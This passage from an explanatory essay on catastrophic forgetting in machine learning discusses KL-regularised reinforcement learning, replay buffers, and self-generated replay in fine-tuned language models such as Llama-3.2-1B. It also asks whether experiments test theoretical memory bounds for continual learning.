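Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, often with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe this as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\Vert p_\alpha)$. The best value of $\beta$ is then $\alpha$, so the model keeps the old behaviour. If the old component is already correct, the pressure on it to drift is exponentially smaller the further apart the two distributions are.

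Replay has a different role here, which is to keep old behaviour in the training batches without changing the optimum. If $\beta$ is 1%, a batch of 64 outputs contains no old behaviour 53% of the time. Drawing 5% of each batch from old data reduces this to 2%.

The two training objectives give different results largely because their targets differ. The target for reinforcement learning includes the old behaviour, which is absent from the fine-tuning data. If the target were $p_n$ alone, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\Vert p_n)$ would also drive $\beta$ to zero. The result therefore supports including old behaviour in the target more than it supports using one direction of the divergence.

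The theoretical model also leaves out prompts. A real prompt usually indicates which behaviour the user wants, so a language model trained with 5% old data can still use its old abilities when a prompt requires them. The evidence consists of proofs about mixtures, which cannot establish how much old data a real model needs.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting in practice either. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) finds that models can lose solutions they had found earlier in the same training run, because the training data shifts as their behaviour changes. The models still forgot when the researchers used the same sequence of outputs for supervised fine-tuning. Mixing in earlier successful outputs reduced the forgetting.

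### How much old data do language models need?

In experiments, replay often needs very little old data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) finds that including even 1% pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture helps limit forgetting. For a run of 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), that is one million tokens of old text.

Some models can generate their own replay data, so they need no stored text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two million parameters on four digit tasks, one after another, including addition and sorting. The model lost its accuracy on earlier tasks under ordinary training but forgot nothing with self-generated replay.

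They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in the hardware description language Verilog. They generated replay data by giving the model only the start-of-text token and letting it continue. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The same penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data. But when Marek and colleagues trained Llama to predict the next token of that text, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that next-token prediction makes the model learn another distribution, while the penalty only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

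Replay worked less well when a model had little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models with six million parameters on different amounts of English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had seen 17,000 could not, even with replay.

How a model first learned a skill also affects how much of it the model later forgets. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies a model trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions. In one stress test, further training lowered its reasoning performance by 72.9 points, and with a small amount of replay the drop was still 39.6 points. A model trained on the solutions only once showed no drop in the same test, even without replay.

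Averages can also hide losses in particular areas. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting separately for each source of pretraining data. A fixed amount of replay reduced forgetting overall, but the sources forgotten most without replay were generally still forgotten most with it. A learner that must do well on every task would therefore need more replay, or better-chosen replay, than one that must do well only on average.

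### Do these experiments test the memory bounds?

None of these experiments tests the worst-case bounds. Chen and colleagues count the model's weights as memory, while benchmarks usually count only stored examples. Llama's self-generated replay stores no examples, but it needs a frozen copy of the old model, which takes about 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. Many benchmarks also let memory grow with the number of tasks. In *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), for example, the buffer keeps a fixed percentage of each task's data, so good results on a long sequence would be consistent with the bound.

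The success of small buffers does not contradict the bound, since images and text are unlikely to resemble its hard classes. The failures of elastic weight consolidation do not confirm it, because that method failed while using more memory than iCaRL. The information-theoretic bounds of Wen and colleagues do not limit the memory a learner needs, so they cannot settle whether the experiments agree with the theory.

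The capacity experiments of Marek and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the theories, because they vary how much room a model has left for new information. But they use two languages and measure average loss. A direct test would give every method the same total number of bits and measure its error on the worst task as tasks are added. The tasks would have to come from a hard class, such as the one based on lines in modular arithmetic. Even then, a network's failure would be hard to interpret, because gradient descent might be unable to learn such tasks however much memory it had.
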